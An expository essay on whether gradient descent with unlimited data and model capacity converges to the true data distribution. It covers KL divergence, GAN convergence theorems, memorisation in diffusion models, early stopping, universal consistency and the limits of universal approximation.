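# Do infinite data and infinite model capacity make gradient descent learn the true distribution?

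## The argument and the terms it uses

A common argument in machine learning holds that a sufficiently expressive model, trained by gradient descent on unlimited data, must eventually reproduce the probability distribution that generated the data. A language model, for example, reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). According to the argument, with enough data and a big enough model, these probabilities would match the real frequencies of the tokens that come next. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states a version of this argument in passing. In that version, a model's prediction loss lies above a minimum set by the text, and reaches it "in the infinite data limit, given sufficient capacity of the model class".

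Looser versions of the argument reach a stronger conclusion. The blog post *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes a period when people expected next-token prediction to lead directly to superintelligence, on the grounds that a perfect predictor can predict everything. The post replies that training on web text approximates the distribution of web text, and better training only improves the approximation. The true distribution is the probability distribution from which the training data come, so it describes the data rather than the facts the data are about. If half the pages on some subject repeat a falsehood, the true distribution contains the falsehood at that rate, and a model that matched the distribution perfectly would reproduce it at the same rate.

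### Log loss and what minimises it

A probabilistic model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, that assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Write p for the true distribution and q for the model's. When an outcome x turns up, log loss charges the model −log q(x). An outcome to which the model gave probability 0.5 costs 0.693; one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.605. (These figures use natural logarithms, and the unit is then the nat. Base 2 gives bits.)

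The population loss is the expected charge when outcomes come from the true distribution:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

This quantity is also called cross-entropy. The empirical loss, by contrast, is the average log loss over a fixed, finite training set. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) formulates learning as minimising log loss against the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example. It then has to restrict the choice of q, because otherwise the best fit is the empirical distribution itself.

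Suppose now that the model is already perfect, so that q = p. It still pays something, because the outcomes are random. That unavoidable charge is the entropy of the true distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). Subtracting it from the population loss leaves

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra expected log loss from predicting with q when the data follow p. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) describes it as the average number of extra bits per message when someone designs a compression code around the wrong distribution q. Training can't change H(p), which doesn't depend on the model, so it can lower the expected loss only by reducing the KL divergence.

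Gibbs' inequality states that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The proof is short and starts from the elementary fact that ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Put u = q(x)/p(x) for each outcome that can occur, multiply by p(x) and add up:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The sums run only over outcomes with p(x) > 0. The last step is an inequality because q may assign some probability to outcomes with p(x) = 0. Both inequalities are equalities only if q(x) = p(x) wherever p(x) > 0. Those probabilities sum to 1, so q(x) must be 0 everywhere else. The population loss therefore has exactly one minimiser, the true distribution.

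The result also applies to text. A language model computes the probability of a whole sequence by multiplying its next-token probabilities. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) states that the next-token log losses therefore add up to the log loss of the full sequence, so the same split into entropy plus KL divergence applies. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the matching identity for predicting an answer Y from an input X, where the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. However, inputs that never occur under the true distribution contribute nothing to the loss, so minimizing it does not determine the model's answers to them.

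### Five premises

Gibbs' inequality identifies the best q, but how a model gets there depends on the training procedure. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small step size, from the parameters. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a few examples. On average, the steps follow the population loss if those examples are always fresh, and the empirical loss if they keep coming from one fixed set.

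Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero. That point may be the global minimum, where the loss is lowest. It may also be a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at all neighbouring points, or a saddle point, which is flat but from which the loss still falls in some direction.

A model's capacity is the range of functions or distributions it can represent, regardless of which one training finds. A target is realisable if some setting of the model's parameters represents it exactly. If no setting represents the true distribution, the model is misspecified.

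With these terms the argument comes apart into five premises:

1. Only the true distribution minimises the expected loss.
2. Unlimited data makes training minimise that expected loss.
3. Unlimited capacity puts the true distribution within the model's reach.
4. Gradient descent approaches the global minimum.
5. It gets there in feasible time.

The limit claim is that q tends to p as data, capacity and training time all grow without bound. It requires premises 1 to 4. Drawing a conclusion about a model that someone could actually train also requires premise 5.

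For log loss, Gibbs' inequality proves premise 1 but does not support the other four. Published statements of the argument tend to mention data and capacity but not the optimiser. The sentence from Cagnetta and colleagues, for example, mentions premises 2 and 3 and assumes premise 4 without stating it. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) is more explicit about premise 3, since it assumes that the true distribution lies in the model class, but it describes convergence to a local minimum as the dataset grows, which is not enough for premise 4.

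The omission can affect how people interpret measurements. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits curves to the loss of models of increasing size and finds that the loss falls towards a constant, which it calls the irreducible loss. It takes that constant as an estimate of the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss as an approximation to the KL divergence, "under plausible assumptions" about the limits of infinite data and compute. Those assumptions are the limit claim. If very large models trained on endless data did not reach the true distribution, the constant would be the entropy plus the remaining KL divergence, and we could not separate the two from the curve alone.

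### A case where everything goes through

All five premises hold in the following example, which is small enough to work by hand. There are three possible outcomes, with true probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The model is a table with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome (z₁, z₂ and z₃). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this function for the outputs of a network.

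Putting this into the population loss gives

L(z) = ln Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ pᵢ zᵢ

and differentiating with respect to one logit gives ∂L/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. The gradient is just the model's probability minus the true one. An outcome that the model rates too low gets its logit raised and an outcome it rates too high gets its logit lowered, in proportion to the error.

With all logits starting at zero, q is uniform, the loss is ln 3, or 1.099 nats, and the gradient is (−0.367, 0.133, 0.233). One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the logits to (0.367, −0.133, −0.233) and lowers the loss to about 0.928 nats.

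| Steps taken | q | Loss (nats) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.099 | 0.297 |
| 1 | (0.464, 0.281, 0.255) | 0.928 | 0.126 |
| 2 | (0.552, 0.244, 0.205) | 0.857 | 0.056 |
| 5 | (0.658, 0.199, 0.142) | 0.810 | 0.008 |
| limit | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 | 0 |

The loss tends to 0.802, the entropy of p. After five steps, the model's probabilities for the common outcomes are nearly right, but its probability for the rarest is still about 40 per cent too high, which illustrates how slowly gradient descent learns rare outcomes.

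What guarantees that the descent never stalls is convexity. A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function can have flat stretches, but it has no local minimum above the global one and no saddle points. The loss here is convex in the logits, and its curvature never exceeds one half in any direction, which makes a step of size 1 comfortably small enough. (If one outcome had true probability zero, the model would still converge, but only by sending that logit towards minus infinity, so it would approach the minimum without ever reaching it.)

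The calculation satisfies the premises. The first follows from Gibbs' inequality. The second was assumed, because the calculation used p itself in the gradient. The third holds because three free logits can represent any distribution that gives all three outcomes some probability. The fourth holds because the loss is convex, and the fifth because a handful of steps was enough.

The derivation doesn't depend on having three outcomes. Given unlimited data, a table with a separate row of logits for every possible context would learn next-token prediction in the same way. But the table would be impractically large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ contexts that are ten tokens long. A neural network avoids the table by computing the logits for all contexts from one shared set of parameters. This makes the problem manageable but removes the guarantee that gradient descent will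 learn the true distribution.

### The argument as a published theorem

The best-known formal version concerns a different kind of model. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into a sample, for instance an image, and the discriminator receives samples from both sources and outputs the probability D(x) that x came from the real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the method, train the discriminator to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

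V = E[log D(x)] for x from p + E[log(1 − D(x))] for x from q

where q is now the distribution of the generator's samples.

Their analysis first fixes the generator and finds the best discriminator. For each x, this discriminator maximises p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D), which gives D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Substituting this into V gives −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q), which depends only on the generator. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture. By Gibbs' inequality, it is zero only when p = q. Only the true distribution therefore minimises the loss, so premise 1 holds for this loss too.

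Proposition 2 of the paper is the convergence claim. If both networks have enough capacity, if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and if each update of q improves the criterion, then q converges to p. The proof looks at V as a function of q with the discriminator held fixed. In that case V is linear in q, since its second term is just a sum of q(x) weighted by log(1 − D(x)). Taking the best discriminator for every q means taking the upper envelope of a family of linear functions, and an upper envelope of linear functions is always convex. Moreover, the slope of V at the current best discriminator is a valid slope of the envelope. An update of q computed against the optimal discriminator is therefore a step of gradient descent on a convex function with one minimum, and sufficiently small steps converge to it. (The proposition as worded asks only for improvement at each step,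 which is a little too weak: improvements can shrink so fast that they add up to a stall. The proof needs actual gradient steps.)

As in the three-outcome table, the updates change the distribution itself, with a separate probability for each x. Goodfellow and colleagues call this setting non-parametric, meaning that they represent a model of infinite capacity by working directly in the space of probability densities. Right after the proof, they add that in practice a network covers only a limited family of distributions, that training adjusts the generator's parameters rather than q, and that a multilayer network introduces multiple critical points (places where the gradient vanishes) in parameter space. They still recommend such networks for their strong performance, "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees".

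Later work follows the same convention. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that their generator matches the true distribution at the global optimum, assuming all models have infinite capacity, and warn that the intuitions do not always transfer to models with parameters. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of the theory, list the limits of Proposition 2. The proposition doesn't estimate how much capacity is enough, guarantee convergence in a finite number of steps, or bound how well the result generalises from a given number of samples. It also requires training the discriminator to its optimum at every step, which is impossible in finite time. Nearly all of these limits concern premises 2, 3 and 5. The concession about parameters concerns premise 4, and it is the one that applies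 well beyond GANs.

### Where the table and the network part ways

Log loss is convex in q and in the logits, but this does not make it convex in a network's parameters.

The loss stays convex when the logits are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) works through the two-outcome case, where the gradient is again the predicted probability minus the target probability, now multiplied by the input. Many weight vectors reach the global minimum in this case, namely all those that match the target's predictions on the training inputs. Because they all make the same predictions on those inputs, the differences between them don't weaken the limit claim.

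One extra layer is enough to change this. Suppose the model in the three-outcome example computes each logit zᵢ as a product of two parameters, aᵢ·bᵢ. It can still represent the same distributions. But flipping the sign of every parameter leaves every product unchanged, so if one setting reaches the true distribution, at loss 0.802, the setting with all signs reversed does too. Halfway between the two, every parameter is zero, q is uniform, and the loss is 1.099. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. Gradient descent can also stop at this midpoint, because the gradient for aᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)·bᵢ, which is zero when bᵢ is zero, and likewise for bᵢ. A model that starts there predicts the uniform distribution forever, even with unlimited data and enough capacity to represent the true distribution.

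This trap is fairly harmless, since it is a saddle point and gradient descent would move away from it if started at a small random point. But it shows that premises 1 to 3 can all hold while premise 4 fails. Convexity in q doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global minimum in a real network, because that depends on how the loss varies with the parameters. However, researchers have recovered a usable form of convexity for some networks of infinite width.

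### What happened to the GAN theorem

Proposition 2 also assumes a perfect discriminator. Three years later, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed how much the result depends on this assumption. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, they studied what follows when the generator wins against a discriminator of limited size. They considered a generator that produces only the examples in a finite sample from the true distribution. If the sample size is roughly n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, they proved that, with high probability, no discriminator with n parameters can do better than chance by more than about ε. This is because there are only so many meaningfully different discriminators with n parameters, and a sample that large gives nearly correct averages for all of them at once.

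Yet the two distributions may be very far apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly cautions in its account of these results that the theorem is about how well the chosen game generalises, and does not guarantee that the game captures every aspect of the data.

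Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test whether trained generators do in fact have little variety. If a source can produce N different items with equal probability, a sample of about √N is likely to contain a repeat. They drew batches of generated faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for near-duplicates. For DCGAN, a widely used convolutional design, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that it could produce at most about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus images in its training set. A rival design called ALI needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests around a million different faces. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

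The method is rough, because it relies on human judgement of what counts as the same face. A generator with great variety would also fail the test if it produced one image very often, though that would be a fault in itself. A further experiment, which Arora and Zhang call crude, fits the theory well: with other settings fixed, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, then levelled off. On this evidence, the GANs of that period fell well short of the true distribution even when their training objective looked close to optimal.

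This means that unlimited data cannot make up for a discriminator of limited size. It is consistent with Proposition 2, since a discriminator of unlimited capacity would detect the missing faces. Arora and colleagues add that even where a good equilibrium exists, whether training finds it "remains widely open".

Log loss is better in this respect because it doesn't rely on a discriminator that the model could fool. If a model's population loss is within 0.01 nats of the entropy, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is at most 0.01 nats, and a model that gives probability zero to something that does occur has infinite loss. But nobody knows the entropy of natural language. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that estimating it by counting is infeasible, because the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length. They instead use the losses of trained models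 as upper bounds that tighten as the training data grow. For short contexts, those losses do settle towards a limiting curve as the data increase, but the losses alone aren't enough to tell whether that curve is the entropy or only the best that these models and this training procedure can do.

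## What infinite data adds, and why the order of limits matters

Premise 2 is that unlimited data makes training minimise the population loss. People use "unlimited data" for three different situations, and the premise is not reliable in all of them. In the first, a training run draws a fresh sample at every step and never reuses one. In the second, a researcher trains separate models on n examples for increasing n and asks how the finished models change. In the third, a run passes over one fixed set repeatedly, which takes unlimited computation but no new data.

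### Fresh samples, growing datasets and endless passes

Fresh samples support the premise most directly. In the three-outcome example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a single draw gives the gradient q − e, where e has a 1 in the position of the outcome drawn and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is q − p, the exact gradient of the population loss. But individual gradients are still noisy when q = p. Drawing the first outcome then gives (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so a model trained with a fixed step size keeps moving off the minimum. Converging there requires step sizes that shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...

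The average is correct only if the draws are independent and the source doesn't change. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time in the first half of the data and 40 per cent in the second. A model that trains on the shuffled data learns 55 per cent, and one that trains on the data in order ends near 40. No single distribution produced the data, so there was no single true distribution for either model to find. Web text from several decades has the same problem. Duplicates are another problem, because a thousand copies of one page give far less information than a thousand independent samples.

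A growing dataset needs the same two conditions and a third. For a single q chosen in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical loss tends to the population loss as n grows. But training uses the sample to choose q, so it favours whichever q happens to fit that sample. We can therefore rely on Premise 2 only if the two losses are simultaneously close for every q that training could reach. This takes more data as the model's capacity increases.

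With endless passes over a fixed set, no amount of computation adds information about p that the set doesn't contain.

### Capacity first or data first

Gibbs' inequality holds for any distribution, including the empirical one. A model of unlimited capacity that fully minimises the empirical loss therefore ends at the empirical distribution, and so memorises the training set. For example, ten draws from the three-outcome source might give counts of 8, 2 and 0, since a sample of ten misses the rarest outcome about 35 per cent of the time. The probabilities given by the table of logits would then converge to (0.8, 0.2, 0). The KL divergence from p would go to infinity, because the model's probability for an outcome that occurs one time in ten would tend to zero.

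With only three outcomes, more draws repair this, since the observed frequencies tend to p. Images and long texts are different, because almost every example is unique. If p is a continuous distribution, the KL divergence from p to a finite sample is infinite for every n. So the result depends on which quantity goes to infinity first:

- Data first: hold the capacity fixed and let n go to infinity. A model that minimises the loss reaches the best distribution within its capacity. Then let the capacity grow, and this best distribution approaches p if premise 3 holds.
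- Capacity first: hold n fixed and let the capacity go to infinity. The model becomes a list of its training examples. It remains one for every n, however large n becomes afterwards.

The capacity-first order looks better under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. By this measure, the sample approaches p. But Yang (2022) points out in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* that in d dimensions the distance shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or about 10³⁰ times as much when d = 100.

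Yang also draws a consequence that is awkward for the whole argument. Training should be able to fit a useful model to any target distribution, since the target could be anything. But if the loss comes from a finite sample, training will fit the model to that sample. The universality required by premises 3 and 4 therefore makes memorisation inevitable, unless training stops early or a penalty changes the objective.

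### A model that nears the truth and then leaves it

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization and Memorization*, analyse a model in which a single run does both. Their bias-potential model takes a simple base distribution P, such as the uniform distribution on a cube, and reweights it:

Q(x) = e^(−V(x)) P(x) / Z

The potential V is low where the model assigns high probability, and Z makes the total probability equal 1. V is a weighted sum of infinitely many random features, which are simple functions of x with fixed inner weights. Training adjusts only the outer weights, and the loss is convex in them, as it was in the logits of the three-outcome table.

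Suppose first that training follows the population loss and that some potential V* of finite norm generates the true distribution. The norm measures how large the outer weights must be. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the KL divergence after time t is at most ‖V* − V₀‖²/(2t), where V₀ is the starting potential. This bound tends to zero as t grows, so the limit claim holds for this model with unlimited data.

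Now replace the population loss by the empirical loss on n samples. With high probability, the bound becomes

KL(p‖q_t) ≤ ‖V* − V₀‖²/(2t) + C·t/√n

where C grows with dimension only as √(log d). The new term comes from comparing two descents that start at the same point, one on each loss. Their gradients differ by at most about √(log d / n), and on a convex loss the two paths separate no faster than that difference multiplied by time. For a while, then, the run on the sample stays close to the run on the true distribution. The first term falls with t and the second rises, and stopping at a time proportional to n^(1/4) balances them, leaving a bound proportional to n^(−1/4). Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in almost any number of dimensions, against 2^d times for the raw sample. (Dimension can still enter through V*, because a complicated target may need very large weights.)

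If training continues indefinitely, the KL divergence goes to infinity. Yang and E prove that if the model converges to a single limit, that limit is the empirical distribution. Otherwise it keeps moving among several degenerate limits, though Yang expects a finer proof to rule this out. In an experiment with 25 samples in one dimension, the fit was best at iteration 160, and by a million iterations the model had concentrated its probability around the 25 points. In one to five dimensions, the error at the best stopping time fell roughly as n^(−0.7) to n^(−0.9), faster than the guarantee.

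Early stopping would not work for every model. Yang contrasts the bias-potential model with a procedure that uses no features and moves the distribution directly, by steepest descent in Wasserstein distance. That procedure takes the shortest path from the starting distribution to the sample, and in general this path never comes near the true distribution. The bias-potential model does better because its features respond only weakly to random differences between the sample and the true distribution.

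### Memorisation in diffusion models

Recent work has found similar phases in diffusion models, which include many image generators. To train one, researchers add random noise to each example and fit a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. For a fixed training set, the exact minimiser of the loss moves a noisy input towards a weighted average of the training examples, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest example, and generation ends by reproducing it.

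Practical diffusion models mostly don't memorise their training data. To find out why, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, so it would start at around 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and around 9 million with 30,000. The delay was still proportional to the number of training images when every step used the whole training set, so that each network had processed every image equally often after the same number of steps. Smaller sets therefore don't lead to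 earlier memorisation just because the network sees each image more often.

The same work describes what happens as both the dataset size n and the number of parameters p vary (p here is not the true distribution). For a given p, there is a threshold n*(p) above which the network can't represent the memorising solution, so it never memorises, even after infinite training. Below the threshold, the network can memorise, and only early stopping prevents it. The order of limits therefore matters, because growing the dataset at fixed p eventually takes n above the threshold, while growing the network at fixed n raises the threshold above n. The experiments covered only 1 to 16 million parameters, and Bonnaire and colleagues say that mapping the full boundary will require a wider range.

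Favero and Sclocchi (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, also found that memorisation time is proportional to dataset size, in both image and language diffusion models. When they trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar, the models learned deeper rules as training went on, so stopping early to avoid memorisation can leave some of the true distribution unlearned. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reviews evidence that large learning rates also prevent memorisation, and that the training loss favours solutions that generalise.

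A low training loss also doesn't always mean that a model has memorised its training data. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analysed training in the kernel regime, where a very wide network's internal features stay frozen and training becomes linear regression on them. The number of samples in their analysis grows in proportion to the dimension d. When training time is proportional to d, the model learns the covariance of the data, meaning how the coordinates vary together. When training time scales as a higher power of d, the training loss vanishes, but the model fits its examples with narrow bumps that have no effect elsewhere, and on new inputs it behaves as if the data were pure noise. The model reproduces training examples only when training time grows faster than every power of d.

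Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues study models that can represent essentially any denoiser when the dimension is fixed. They prove that when data and dimension grow together, the samples follow a Gaussian distribution until at least the onset of overfitting, whatever the shape of the true distribution. A dataset can therefore grow without bound and still be too small if the dimension grows with it. They suggest that feature learning, architectural structure or low-dimensional data could avoid this limitation.

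### Growing data, width and training time together

A positive theorem has to control all these quantities at once. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves one for predicting a yes-or-no label y from an input x. The inputs must be bounded, but the distribution is otherwise arbitrary, and the labels may be noisy. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains only the weights going into those units, using the logistic loss (log loss for two outcomes).

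As the number of samples, the width and the number of steps all grow, the population loss of the selected network tends to the lowest value any function could achieve. Its predicted probabilities also converge to the true probability of y given x, in mean square over the inputs, because the excess loss is at least twice their mean squared error. For example, an excess of 0.02 nats means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. This convergence proves the limit claim for conditional probabilities in a network trained by gradient descent.

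To get within order ε of the minimum on general data, the proof uses about 1/ε² samples, 1/(8ε) steps and a width of 1/ε^(40/3). Halving ε therefore takes 4 times the samples, twice the steps and roughly 10,000 times the width. If someone knew in advance how far the weights should move from their starting values, the width would need to grow only as 1/ε⁸, and easy data would need even less width. One schedule the theorem allows has a million samples, 125 steps and a width of 10⁴⁰. No one could build such a network, so the theorem supports the limit claim but not premise 5.

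The schedule also stops long before the network fits every label. Ji and colleagues study rules in one dimension that match every training label and don't switch their answer between two neighbouring examples with the same label. On typical noisy data, the error of any such rule stays above the optimum by a fixed amount, however large n becomes. This shows what can happen without early stopping, but it doesn't prove that a network must stop early.

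Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training example, shows why. Suppose the label is "yes" with probability 0.7 everywhere. Always answering "yes" is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Copying a neighbour is wrong whenever two independent labels disagree, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time, and more data does not lower this error rate. The learner fails even as the dataset grows to infinity because its capacity to fit noise grows as fast as the dataset. The result leaves open whether rules of this kind do better in higher dimensions.

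### Consistency without a rate

Statisticians call a learning method consistent for a distribution if its expected loss tends to the optimum as the sample size n grows. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) distinguishes this from universal consistency, which requires the same for every distribution. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that universally consistent methods exist. One is a vote among the k nearest neighbours, where k goes to infinity but k/n goes to zero. A larger k means more averaging and less capacity to fit noise, so Stone's condition lets capacity grow, but more slowly than the data. Copying the single nearest neighbour violates the condition because k stays at 1 and no averaging takes place.

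Stone's result resembles the limit claim, but Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that universal consistency comes with no guaranteed speed. For any learning method and any sequence of errors that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's excess error does not stay below that sequence. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) gives the noiseless version, in which a learner can eventually find any measurable function (in practice, any labelling rule one could describe), but no single bound on the rate covers them all.

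*Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) calls a rate uniform if the same constants serve every distribution, and universal if the constants may depend on the distribution. Devroye's theorem rules out even the weaker, universal guarantee when the learner must handle every distribution. Restricting the set of candidate functions can make a universal rate possible again. For yes-or-no labels with noise, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves that the best achievable excess error falls into one of four classes: e^(−n), e^(−o(n)) (slightly slower than exponential), o(n^(−1/2)) (faster than one over the square root of n), or arbitrarily slow. The fastest rate requires a finite set of candidates, and sets that are rich enough in a precise combinatorial sense fall into the last class.

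The exponents of Ji and colleagues don't contradict this, because Ji and colleagues treat the size of the weights that an idealised, infinitely wide reference model needs to approximate the true probabilities as a constant. For any ε, some finite size is enough, which is why the method is consistent. But the size may grow without limit as ε shrinks, at a rate that depends on the unknown distribution. So someone who knows only that a method converges can't say how close it is to the true distribution after a trillion examples.

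### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

Language models have usually trained mostly on text they had not seen before, but this may not last. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold each year. They therefore fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss on new text could go with unlimited computation.

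Under the standard recipe of repeating the data and enlarging the model, too many passes raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters by shrinking all parameters slightly at every step, fixed this. The best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned, the loss fell steadily as the number of parameters N (in billions) grew, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43. Extrapolating to infinite N gives a loss of 3.43.

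They then tried ensembles, averaging the logits of several models trained from different random seeds. For large ensembles, training each model with more passes and less weight decay improved the result further.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | What grows without limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best setting | nothing | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | parameters | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | members | 3.34 |
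| The same ensemble, retuned | members | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | members and parameters | 3.17 |

All but the first of these losses are extrapolations from fitted curves. Kim and colleagues estimate that the 3.43 figure varies by up to 0.02 between random seeds, and the last figure is an extrapolation from other extrapolated values. But the gaps between recipes are larger than that variation, and an ensemble of three models had a measured loss below the 3.43 limit.

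Recipes with unlimited compute reach different limits because a finite sample doesn't determine p, and each recipe fills in what the sample leaves open differently. Weight decay changes what training minimises, so an ever larger model trained with it need not end at the empirical distribution. Changing the amount of decay changes the minimiser, and therefore the limit.

For ensembles, the gain has an exact expression. Averaging the logits of K models gives each token a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, so that

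loss of the ensemble = average loss of the members + the average of log Z

where Z is the sum of those geometric means over all possible tokens. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is never positive. It is zero only where the members agree. If two members give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) to the same two tokens, then Z is about 0.894, and the ensemble's loss is 0.11 nats below the members' average.

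The ensemble members have the same data and differ only in their seeds, so the gain from ensembling comes from disagreements that the data didn't settle. If every member reached the true distribution, they would all agree and ensembling would gain nothing. The limits of the different recipes should therefore get closer as the data grow. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to infinite data, where the fitted losses for the standard, regularised and combined recipes all lie between 1.89 and 1.96. They note that the limits would be equal if all the recipes reached the entropy of text. But each fit uses only four dataset sizes, and all the recipes use the same architecture and optimiser, so their agreement doesn't show that the shared limit is the entropy.

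## Infinite capacity and the best wrong answer of a misspecified model

Kim and colleagues' recipes share a limit, and whether it is the entropy of text depends partly on premise 3, that a model with unlimited capacity can represent the true distribution. The usual support for this premise is the universal approximation theorem.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. Given an input x, which is a list of d numbers, such a network with k neurons computes

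g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_k σ(a_k·x + b_k)

where σ is a fixed continuous function, the activation, and the a, b and c are the weights. Suppose that σ is not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f on a compact set (one that is closed and bounded, such as the cube [0,1]^d) and every ε > 0, some number of neurons and some choice of weights give |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in the set.

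In a probabilistic model, the functions to approximate are the logits. If the true probabilities vary continuously with the input and never reach zero, their logits are also continuous, and a large enough network can match all of them to within ε. The KL divergence is then at most ε²/2, so an error of 0.1 in every logit gives a divergence of at most 0.005 nats. Under these conditions, a network can come arbitrarily close to the true conditional distribution, as premise 3 requires.

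The theorem requires a continuous target, because a continuous network must be wrong by at least one half somewhere near a jump from 0 to 1. It also guarantees nothing outside the compact set. A finite ReLU network with a single input follows a straight line once the input is large enough, so it can't track a sine wave forever. Even on the compact set, the theorem guarantees only approximation. A network of any given size is usually still misspecified, and the error approaches zero only along a sequence of ever larger networks. Universality isn't special to neural networks, since Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have the same property.

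The theorem leaves out how many neurons the approximation takes and whether training would find the right weights.

### How many neurons it takes

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, considers functions on the interval [0,1] whose slope never exceeds 1. If we cut the interval into 1/ε equal pieces and connect the function's values at the endpoints of each piece with straight lines, the error is at most ε. A ReLU network needs about one neuron per piece, so an error of 0.1 takes about ten neurons. On a 100-dimensional cube, the same approach needs a grid of about 10¹⁰⁰ points.

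Smoother functions need fewer parameters, but Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that smoothness alone doesn't solve the problem. Take all functions on [0,1]^d whose derivatives up to order r are at most 1 in size. Suppose that some method describes each function by n numbers, which vary continuously with the function, and recovers every function to within ε. Then

n ≥ c·ε^(−d/r)

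where c depends only on r. With d = 100, r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is c·10⁵⁰. Halving the error multiplies it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, whatever the value of c. This exponential growth with dimension is the curse of dimensionality. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one-hidden-layer networks can match the bound, so they are as efficient as any method of this kind and still need exponentially many parameters.

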